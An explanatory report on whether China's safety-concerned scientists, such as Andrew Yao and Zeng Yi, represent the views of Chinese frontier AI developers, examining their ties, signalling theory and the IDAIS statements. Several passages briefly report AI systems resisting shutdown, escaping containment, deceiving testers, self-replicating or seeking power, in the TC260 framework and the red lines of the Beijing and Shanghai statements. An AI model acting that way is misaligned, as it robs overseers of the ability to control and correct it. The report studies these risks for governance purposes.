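# Whether China's safety-concerned scientists speak for its frontier AI companies

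## The scientists who sign, the companies that build, and the ties between them

Since 2023 a small circle of senior Chinese scientists and former officials has signed international statements warning that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe. Nearly all of them work at universities or state institutes, while China's strongest AI models mostly come from technology groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek. People abroad who want to know how Chinese companies regard extreme risk will probably find the scientists' statements first, since those are signed, translated and easy to find. How well the statements reflect the companies' views depends on who the signers are, who runs the companies, and what connects them.

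A safety statement is a public text on AI risk that named people sign in their own capacity. The risks include misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with building weapons, and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Opening a closed-door workshop in Shanghai in July 2026, Andrew Yao, the best known of the Chinese signers, named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion as the three main risks of the most advanced AI, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

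Many of the statements come from private meetings of experts from rival countries who do not negotiate for their governments, a format diplomats call Track II. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings to the Cold War scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The main series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Zhang Ya-Qin started in October 2023 with two foreign scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It had met five times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

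### The signers

Andrew Yao is the most influential of these scientists. He grew up in Taiwan, took doctorates in physics at Harvard and computer science at Illinois, and taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before joining Tsinghua, the Beijing university that trains much of China's technical elite, in 2004, according to his Tsinghua University biography. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, describes him as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In June 2026 he headed Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a separate research body. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, report that Xi Jinping has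 sent him a public letter of praise. He has nonetheless spoken bluntly about the danger, telling the audience at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that unless people act, "we are going to be eliminated".

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the search company that also trains the Ernie models, from 2014 to 2019. He now holds a chair in AI science at Tsinghua and is the founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. He is the only person described here who previously held a senior post at one of the main developers.

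Xue Lan, a policy scholar, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and, according to Singer and colleagues, an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. He and Yao also co-wrote, with others, a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

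Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, studies ethics and brain-inspired AI. He has been more involved with the United Nations than the others, having served on its High-level Advisory Body on AI and briefed the Security Council on extinction risk in 2023. That year he also signed the one-sentence statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In China, he sits on the national committee that helps shape AI governance policy and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

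Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She is concerned about safety but also defends Chinese practice. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she argued that openly published models are easier to check for faults, countering Bengio's warning that publishing ever stronger ones could end in catastrophe.

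Gao Wen and Gong Ke belong to the circle more loosely, since neither is among the signatories that IDAIS lists for its first three meetings. Gao directs a major AI research laboratory and is a dean at Peking University. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human thinking. He and his co-authors argued that, without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan considers the paper notable because of Gao's standing. Gao serves on several high-level government advisory bodies, and as of August 2024 he was the only scientist to have led the Politburo, the top tier of the Communist Party, in a study session on AI. The Politburo held a second such session in April 2025. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Academic Committee* lists Gong Ke, an engineer and former president of Nankai University,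 as a member of the academic committee of Xue's institute. Gao, Yao, Zhang and Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-founded the dialogues, are also members.

These biographies mostly show ties to the state. Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China's system often carry policy ideas to senior leaders, and Xue, Zeng and Gao hold or have held positions that let them do this. If any of them changed what a company does, it would most likely be through a ministry's rule, which is slower than an instruction from the company's own management and easier for outsiders to see. Even in policy, however, Singer and colleagues judge theirs to be a minority position, as the focus remains heavily on development and competitiveness.

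### The companies

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains models at or near the strongest level. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models, and warn that which organisations are the most advanced could change within months. Nine companies matter most for comparison with the scientists. The names in the last column are current as of early 2026.

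| Developer | What it is | Main models | Who leads its model work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group | Qwen | Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Doubao, Seed | Wu Yonghui, formerly of Google |
| Tencent | Games and messaging group | Hunyuan | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist, formerly of OpenAI |
| Baidu | Search company | Ernie | Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive |
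| DeepSeek | Start-up in Hangzhou | V and R series | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up in Beijing | Kimi | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Start-up from Tsinghua | GLM | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, chief scientist |
| MiniMax | Start-up in Shanghai | M series | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive |
| StepFun | Start-up in Shanghai | Step | Jiang Daxin, founder and chief executive |

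At most of the start-ups, the founder still runs the company and sets the direction of research, so the company's intentions are largely the founder's. The intentions of the large groups are harder to determine. A research chief at Tencent or ByteDance is a senior employee whose product plans and release dates also pass through business managers, and the groups recruit such people from abroad and replace them quickly. A remark by Tencent's chief AI scientist is therefore weaker evidence about Tencent than a remark by Liang is about DeepSeek.

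Most of these companies publish at least some of their models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, then run and alter it without the developer's supervision. This has worked well for the companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Open weights also bear directly on the scientists' worries, because a developer cannot recall them if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model.

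Baidu's Robin Li had been one of China's loudest advocates of keeping models closed, but in June 2025 the company opened the weights of Ernie 4.5. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the general shift toward open models to competitive pressure from other open models, researchers' desire for standing in the global AI community, and government support, and they do not cite the safety-concerned scientists as a factor.

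### What connects them

Ties between scientists and companies vary widely in strength. Someone who holds a post, a board seat or a controlling stake has authority and can order a test or stop a release. A scientist whom the executives will meet and listen to has access. Former classmates, colleagues and teachers may have only acquaintance, which makes a phone call possible, but an outsider can infer very little from it about the company's plans.

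The closest tie between the signers and the companies is at Zhipu, now Z.ai, which a group of Tsinghua researchers founded in 2019 on the work of their university laboratory. Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor of computer science, signed the statement from the dialogue in Venice in September 2024. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, had signed the one from Beijing that March. Two of the signers therefore have authority over a frontier developer. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin also work at Tsinghua, so they know Tang and very likely have access to him, but sharing an employer gives them no authority over the company. Z.ai has also been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so its managers answer to outside investors as well.

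Li Hang, listed by IDAIS as ByteDance's head of research, also signed in Beijing in March 2024. About a year later, ByteDance brought in Wu Yonghui from Google to lead its main model team. A signature from someone inside a company reflects the authority that person had when signing, and at large companies that authority can pass to someone else within months.

**Yao's students.** At Tsinghua, Yao created an extremely selective undergraduate programme in computer science known as the Yao Class. Sheehan notes that its graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Some now hold real power at the developers, including Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, and Yin Qi, a founder of the computer-vision company Megvii, who became chairman of StepFun in January 2026. The evidence doesn't show that Yao passed his fears about AI on to them. The Yao Class selects for mathematical talent and teaches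 the theory of computing, and most of its graduates passed through before Yao began to speak often about extreme risk in 2023. He does know his former students, and has access to them when they are willing to talk to him. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has a similar tie to Tang Jie, who taught him at Tsinghua, but the two now run rival companies.

Zhang Ya-Qin's authority at Baidu ended when he left in 2019, but his access probably continued, since a former president knows the managers and how they decide. His present institute has a more current link to industry through a joint laboratory with ByteDance's Seed team, and researchers from the two published work on training methods together in 2025. This gives access at the level of working scientists, far from decisions about whether to release a model.

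Shares in a developer would be the strongest tie, but neither IDAIS nor Singer and colleagues mention any in their biographies of Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Fu, and the posts they list include no current job at a developer. This is weak evidence, because academics' biographies routinely leave out investments. In late May 2026, a headline in *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest from the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a Chinese engineering centre for industrial security, relayed an unconfirmed report that the national semiconductor fund, a state investor, would lead DeepSeek's first outside financing round, at a valuation of 45 billion dollars before the new money. If the report is right, officials would gain a means of influencing DeepSeek that no professor has.

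The dialogues give the scientists some access to company executives. On the second day of the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives. After the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they again met officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies. In their account on the IDAIS site, the organisers do not name the executives. They write that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but they report no reaction from the chief executives.

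Two state-backed laboratories both develop AI models and take part in the safety dialogues. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the Intern series of models. It also co-hosted the 2025 dialogue and, with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and a set of tests on Chinese and foreign systems, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement. Meinhardt and colleagues list the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the developers of open models. The academy is also closely involved in the dialogues, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an overview by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Its founding chairman, its chairman and its director have each signed at least one of the statements.

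In these laboratories, people who worry publicly about extreme risk have authority over the training of models, but neither institution sets policy for Alibaba or DeepSeek. State support also lets the laboratories do safety work that a start-up short of chips and cash might put off. Their conduct shows what Chinese engineers can do about safety, but it is a poor guide to what a company will choose to do.

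Company staff and the state laboratories sit on some of the same bodies. In October 2023, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other companies initiated a committee on AI security governance under the China Cyberspace Security Association. Its first 58 members included the Beijing Academy and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, an article from the time by the trade reporter Greg Gao. Shared membership gives the two groups access to each other. But the Chinese word *anquan*, used in the committee's title, means both safety and security, and in official use it has often meant network security or the control of politically sensitive content. A company that joins a committee on *anquan* has therefore not necessarily taken a view on loss of control.

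The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, comes nearest to giving the worried scientists an institution of their own. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, which Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute organised, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. Its Chinese name calls it a "network" and puts development before safety. The network consists of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation where Zeng works, and two research centres linked to the industry ministry. No company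 is among them, and the Institute for AI International Governance listed the same eight founders in July 2026. At the launch no one had announced a director, and Tsinghua served as the contact point, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). AI Frontiers names Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu Ying and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, among its leaders. In 2025 the association had no staff or budget of its own, though an official of the state planning commission had confirmed that the government backed it. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models at home. It has no authority over companies but does have some access to them. Enterprises sent people to its workshop in July 2026, and a set of voluntary company commitments was reissued under its name in 2025.

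### A report that both sides worked on

Scientists and companies both take part in a programme on AI safety and governance run by the World Internet Conference, the organisation behind China's annual internet gathering in Wuzhen. The conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as the programme's leaders, and Alibaba Group, Kingsoft Cloud and Lenovo among its corporate members. The programme produced a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, which proposes a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations.

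The list of people at the front of the report includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax alongside Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who signed two of the IDAIS statements, and foreign academics such as Wendy Hall of Southampton. This is contact between a leading signer and three of the nine developers, and it has lasted longer than one meeting with executives.

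The list is hard to interpret because it gives little detail about what the company employees did. Its heading covers members of the programme, invited experts, and anyone who "provided contents or comments", so it could include an engineer who sent in two corrections and, it seems, a member who sent in nothing. The writing group appears to have been much narrower: Zeng and four colleagues from his own institutes, researchers from a university of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the conference's staff. If so, scientists and officials drafted the text and company staff reviewed it. That would show that Zeng had access to the companies, and it would be mild evidence that Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax were content for their employees' names to appear alongside his. A company also risks little by letting two employees be named in a report whose recommendations concern the United Nations.

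The list does not include ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or StepFun, or anyone who leads model work at the three companies that did take part.

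## What a scientist's signature can show about a company

A scientist can speak for a company in three senses. The scientist may have a mandate, meaning the company authorised the statement. The statement may be a good forecast, meaning it helps readers predict the company's conduct. Or the scientist may have influence, meaning the statement changes what the company does. Any one of these can be present without the others. For example, a press officer has a mandate but may know nothing about the company's next model. A retired executive may correctly predict that model's release date without having a mandate.

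Mandate is the easiest to check, because a company usually grants it openly by appointing a spokesperson, sending an officer to sign in its name, or publishing the text as its own policy. People sign safety statements as individuals, so even Zhang Peng's signature in Beijing in March 2024 did not commit Z.ai, the company he runs. His signature was still a fair guide to what the company would sign. Sheehan notes that two months later Z.ai, then called Zhipu, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.

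To test whether scientists' statements predict what companies do, an observer would write down in advance what each statement implies and then count how often those predictions come true. One prediction might be that a company will publish tests for weapons-related knowledge within a year. The observer would also need to compare the signers' companies with ones that have no tie to them. If every developer publishes such tests because a regulator requires them, a correct prediction doesn't show that the scientist's statement was informative. With nine main developers and about three years of statements, there will be few predictions to count.

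Influence is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing roughly what the company would otherwise have done. Good evidence would be a company that changes a release and cites its consultation with a scientist as the reason, or a ministry that turns a scientist's proposal into a rule that companies then follow. Timing alone proves little, since customers, rivals and officials can all push a company the same way at the same time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know most about testing frontier models often have no regulatory or political authority.

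### Why the cost of a signal matters

A company that signs a pledge may mean it or may only want the publicity, and the pledge reads the same either way. Governments face this problem in a crisis, because states that would fight and states that would back down both gain from sounding determined. The usual answer in international relations is the costly signal, an act whose consequences would deter a party that lacked the stated intention.

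*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can signal their foreign policy interests. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters at home will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's game models of the two, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case.

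Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) showed one way in which even an expensive act can mislead. A state that mobilises its military spends the money whether or not it fights, but it also becomes more likely to win, which gives it more reason to fight. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing is possible in equilibrium.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek argued that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal cover only half of the possible cases. A sender can bear the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender goes on to do, which makes four combinations. An American nuclear base abroad involves two of them, since building it is a sunk cost and maintaining it is what Quek calls an installment cost. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, applied all four kinds to AI in 2023, and the examples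 in the table follow its list.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems over many years |
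| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers some of the money | Investing in models that people can interpret |

Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find signals with each kind of cost. For three of the kinds, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and only a high cost raised credibility. Reducible costs raised it even when they were low. The experiments tested what persuades people, not what is true, but they suggest that people rightly discount a pledge that costs its signer almost nothing.

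The theory needs some care when the sender is a company because, as CSET warns, companies may think about costs differently from governments. For instance, keeping a model's weights private looks like a sacrifice for a developer that has built its reputation on open models, but it also lets the developer charge for access.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that a government can easily make whether or not it is sincere, and that therefore prove little. But they think officials who stress the same goals over years give their listeners some evidence, and that regular meetings help to show whether intentions are changing.

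Several of the difficulties they describe apply to AI developers too. A company's intentions can change after the signal, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. A company that promised caution when its models were second-rate may also have far more to gain from breaking the promise once it has the best model in the world. Spending money in advance may not show that a party is honest, since one that plans to break its word can gain the most from being believed. A developer that intended to release everything might still pay for a safety laboratory if this kept regulators away.

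Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and Chinese customers may care as little about what their supplier signed at a summit abroad.

American companies provide some evidence of how well voluntary pledges predict what companies do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they had made to the American government from 2023. Twelve earned the point for advancing AI safety research, which most of them had commercial reasons to do anyway, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, so the signatures did carry some information. The paper concludes that future commitments need clearer definitions and some means of public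 verification to affect what companies do.

### An example with invented numbers

How much an observer should learn from a signal depends on how much more likely one kind of company is to produce it than another. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

In this section, a company is careful if it would hold back a model it found to be unsafe, and careless if it would not. An observer initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a particular company is careful. This is like picking a company at random from a hundred, of which 40 are careful and 60 are careless.

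Suppose the company signs a free pledge. The observer thinks 90% of careful companies would sign and 80% of careless ones, since signing is good publicity for both. Out of 40 careful companies and 60 careless ones, 36 careful and 48 careless companies would then sign. Careful companies make up 43% of the signers, compared with 40% of all the companies, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the signature.

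Now suppose the company finishes a model and withholds it. Half of the careful companies would do this over the period (the rest never find a model of theirs unsafe), and so would 5% of the careless ones. That gives 20 careful companies and 3 careless ones, so the estimated chance that the company is careful rises to 87%.

If an outside scientist is 70% likely to sign a statement whatever the company is like, the signature accompanies 28 of the careful companies and 42 of the careless ones. Careful companies still make up 40% of those with a signature.

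| What the observer sees | Careful companies, out of 40 | Careless companies, out of 60 | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company signs a free pledge | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| The company declines to sign it | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| The company withholds a finished model | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| A scientist with no tie to it signs | 28 | 42 | 40% |
| A scientist with a tie to it signs | 24 | 24 | 50% |

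The last row assumes a tie strong enough that the scientist would sign 60% of the time if the company were careful and 40% if it were careless. That tie could exist because the company's managers encourage an adviser to sign or quietly discourage it, or because the adviser has seen how they make decisions and signs partly for that reason. It could also exist because the scientist persuaded the company to be careful, or because something else influenced both of them, such as a signal from Beijing that safety is now in favour. An observer who relies on a scientist's signature should be able to say which of these explains the tie.

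In this example, refusing to sign is more informative than signing, because so few companies of either kind refuse. Repeated pledges add less information than independent ones would, because the wish for good publicity that produced the first would also produce the rest. Ten free pledges would together raise the estimate to 68% only if they were independent.

The 87% depends almost entirely on the assumption that careless companies rarely withhold a finished model. They might withhold one because they have too few chips to serve it, because they can get a better price for private access, or because a ministry ordered them to. If 30% of careless companies would withhold a model for such reasons, the estimate falls to 53%. The same caution applies to the models whose hacking ability Chinese companies reduced in October and November 2026, and to the release policy that DeepSeek published that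 December.

### Whether the Chinese experts mean what they say

People who follow Chinese AI policy disagree about how to interpret Chinese experts' warnings. The most hopeful reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo last updated on 13 October 2026, collects Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI. Eight of its thirteen entries come from senior officials, state bodies and the declaration that China and other governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. The other five come from the China AI Safety and Development Association and from academics, including Yao, Zeng and Xue.

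None of the thirteen quotes a company. MIRI says it is compiling statements by the government and prominent figures, so it hasn't left out anything it promised to include. But drawing a conclusion about Alibaba or DeepSeek from the memo requires a further argument about how companies respond to the state.

The companies' absence is not good evidence of indifference either. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate. Careful and careless Chinese companies are therefore both likely to say little in public, so their silence does little to show which kind they are.

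Some of MIRI's entries are much stronger evidence about the state than others. Speeches at Davos and the United Nations commit the state to very little. A September 2026 framework from TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI, is probably stronger evidence, because companies may later have to follow standards that build on it. It lists deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models and discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or broke out of containment.

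At the other extreme, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him and argues that he is wrong.

Logogram accepts that political limits affect what Chinese experts say. Prudent people avoid contradicting the Party, and some repeat messages officials have given them. But where the leadership hasn't settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom to comment on their own subject, so what they say is some indication of what they think. Logogram also considers the warnings unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of those it cites are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to domestic audiences that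 nobody promoted abroad.

This argument is good for those speeches but weaker for joint statements with foreign scientists, because the organisers translate and publicise those statements for an international audience. A scientist who says the same thing in both is more credible.

Logogram suggests that some experts may talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted technical visionaries, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and has little substance. Money can matter too. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China who has long warned about AI's unreliability, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems.

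Two of the scientists Logogram discusses run or have run their own laboratories, so their statements can be compared with their institutions' spending. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote as early as 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and he has urged as much investment in responding to risks as in development. Yet according to Logogram, his academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

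Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory began to speak publicly about safety more recently than Huang, and argues that it should advance at the same pace as capability. His laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. How long each man had been worried was therefore a poor guide to which institution would do more safety research. Both have far more authority over their institutions than Yao or Xue has over any company, yet Huang's statements still did not reliably predict what his own academy would do.

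Singer and colleagues read the scientists differently, as policy entrepreneurs who promote an idea inside a political system until officials take it up. On this view the scientists' concern is real, but its main audience is the leadership. The launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association was a victory for them, and Singer and colleagues take a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the scientists may be influencing the top leadership.

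There is some evidence of such movement in official language. Sheehan points out that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 echoed the call for human control in the 2021 norms from Xue's committee. According to MIRI, Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July 2026. The committee may have influenced officials, or officials may have wanted the phrase for their own reasons, since party leaders had already spoken for years of "controllable" AI, by which they seem to have meant national control over the technology.

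Singer and colleagues are cautious, and think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. If the policy entrepreneurs succeed, a ministry will issue a binding requirement. Companies' compliance would then show that the scientists influenced the state, but it would show little about whether the companies share their concern.

### What Soviet scientists' assurances were worth

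For much of the Cold War, Western scientists who talked with Soviet colleagues were similarly unsure whom those colleagues represented. Historians now know how some of those conversations turned out.

In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to let American seismologists place instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The project was relevant to a long dispute about whether outsiders could detect underground explosions well enough to police a ban on testing. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy who also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, led the Soviet side of the project, which had official backing. Within a few months the Americans had a station running at Karkaralinsk, in a region normally closed to foreigners. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each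 other's test sites.

Velikhov's statements about verification were thus a good forecast of what his government would allow. The Americans didn't have to rely on them for long, because foreign seismometers were installed in Kazakhstan, which no private scientist could have arranged without the state's consent.

Soviet assurances about biological weapons, by contrast, were false. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy, had helped persuade the leadership to fund the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and in 1988 a group of Soviet medical experts travelled to the United States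 to present this explanation to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak.

An American who relied on rank or official approval could not have told these cases apart. Velikhov and Ovchinnikov held the same office in the same academy, and the medical experts who came in 1988 had the state's permission to speak, as Velikhov did. Personal honesty wasn't a reliable guide either, because the programme was secret and a Soviet biologist could have honestly denied that it existed. The seismic project was more trustworthy because it let foreigners collect their own data. Western inspectors didn't enter Biopreparat's institutes until 1991, after Pasechnik had told them where to look.

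The comparison with China is loose in one respect. The Soviet state employed the scientists and also ran the weapons programmes, whereas Yao's university and DeepSeek are separate organisations, so a Chinese professor's assurance is one step further from the people who build the models. However, outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission from the company or Beijing, an advantage that Western biologists lacked. Withholding a finished model may be the strongest signal of caution that a developer can send, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the model was dangerous.

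## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Chinese and foreign scientists have met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and each time signed a joint text on the dangers of advanced AI. The organisers have published the signers' names, so readers can count how many of the Chinese signers worked for a frontier developer and compare that with the number of foreign signers who did.

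### How a meeting produces a statement

None of the four founders (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and Turing Award winner) works for a frontier developer. The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings. At the time of the 2024 Venice meeting it was a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Local partners vary by meeting and have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai, and an Oxford University institute in London.

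IDAIS does not name its donors, but it rules out funding from corporate AI laboratories. This protects the wording of its statements from companies that might want to soften it. It also means no company has paid for the statements, so they cannot count as costly signals from companies.

The meetings last two to four days. Participants first discuss the risks and possible rules in closed sessions, then write a consensus text, which each person signs individually. In Beijing they finished the text by the end of the first day, which suggests that someone arrived with a draft. Tsinghua University reports that in London they drafted and signed the text over three days. At several meetings they then took the text straight to officials or company executives.

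Every participant must accept a consensus text, and the participants in Beijing included a former Chinese vice minister, the chief executive of Zhipu and several foreign professors. The text is probably milder than Yao or Bengio would write alone, and somewhat bolder than some of the others would propose.

### What the signers asked of governments and developers

**Oxford, October 2023.** The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The signers released their statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's centre at Berkeley. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, require independent audits of frontier developers, and define red lines that would force any system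 crossing them to be shut down. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which outsiders could check only if companies published their budgets in enough detail.

**Beijing, March 2024.** A red line is a capability, behaviour or level of risk that a text says must not be reached, and the Beijing signers set out five:

- No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
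- No system should act to gain undue power or influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious losses.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other four.

The last red line is included because tests can't enforce the others if a model can fool its testers. The signers asked governments to register large models and training runs and to enforce the red lines through domestic rules and international agreements. They repeated the one-third spending demand to developers. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as applying mainly to governments.

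**Venice, September 2024.** This meeting focused on enforcement. The signers judged that highly capable systems were likely within decades and possibly imminent. They proposed that each country's AI safety authority join international agreements on emergency preparedness, with model registration and plans for incidents. States could punish non-compliance, for example by making compliance a condition of access to their markets. Noema published this passage in full. The main demand on developers in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* is that each company prove to its domestic regulators that nothing it builds or releases will breach limits like the five from Beijing. The burden of proof would be on the company, so a regulator would not have to find the danger first.

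In Shanghai in July 2025, the signers wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, and they gave examples. They asked governments to require safety evaluations from developers and called for an international body to coordinate on red lines that outsiders could verify. They wanted developers to test models rigorously, including with deliberate attacks to find faults, and to monitor them before and after release. They also urged research into systems that are safe by design.

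The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mostly with misuse. In the meeting's statement, the signers predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test frontier models, and make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

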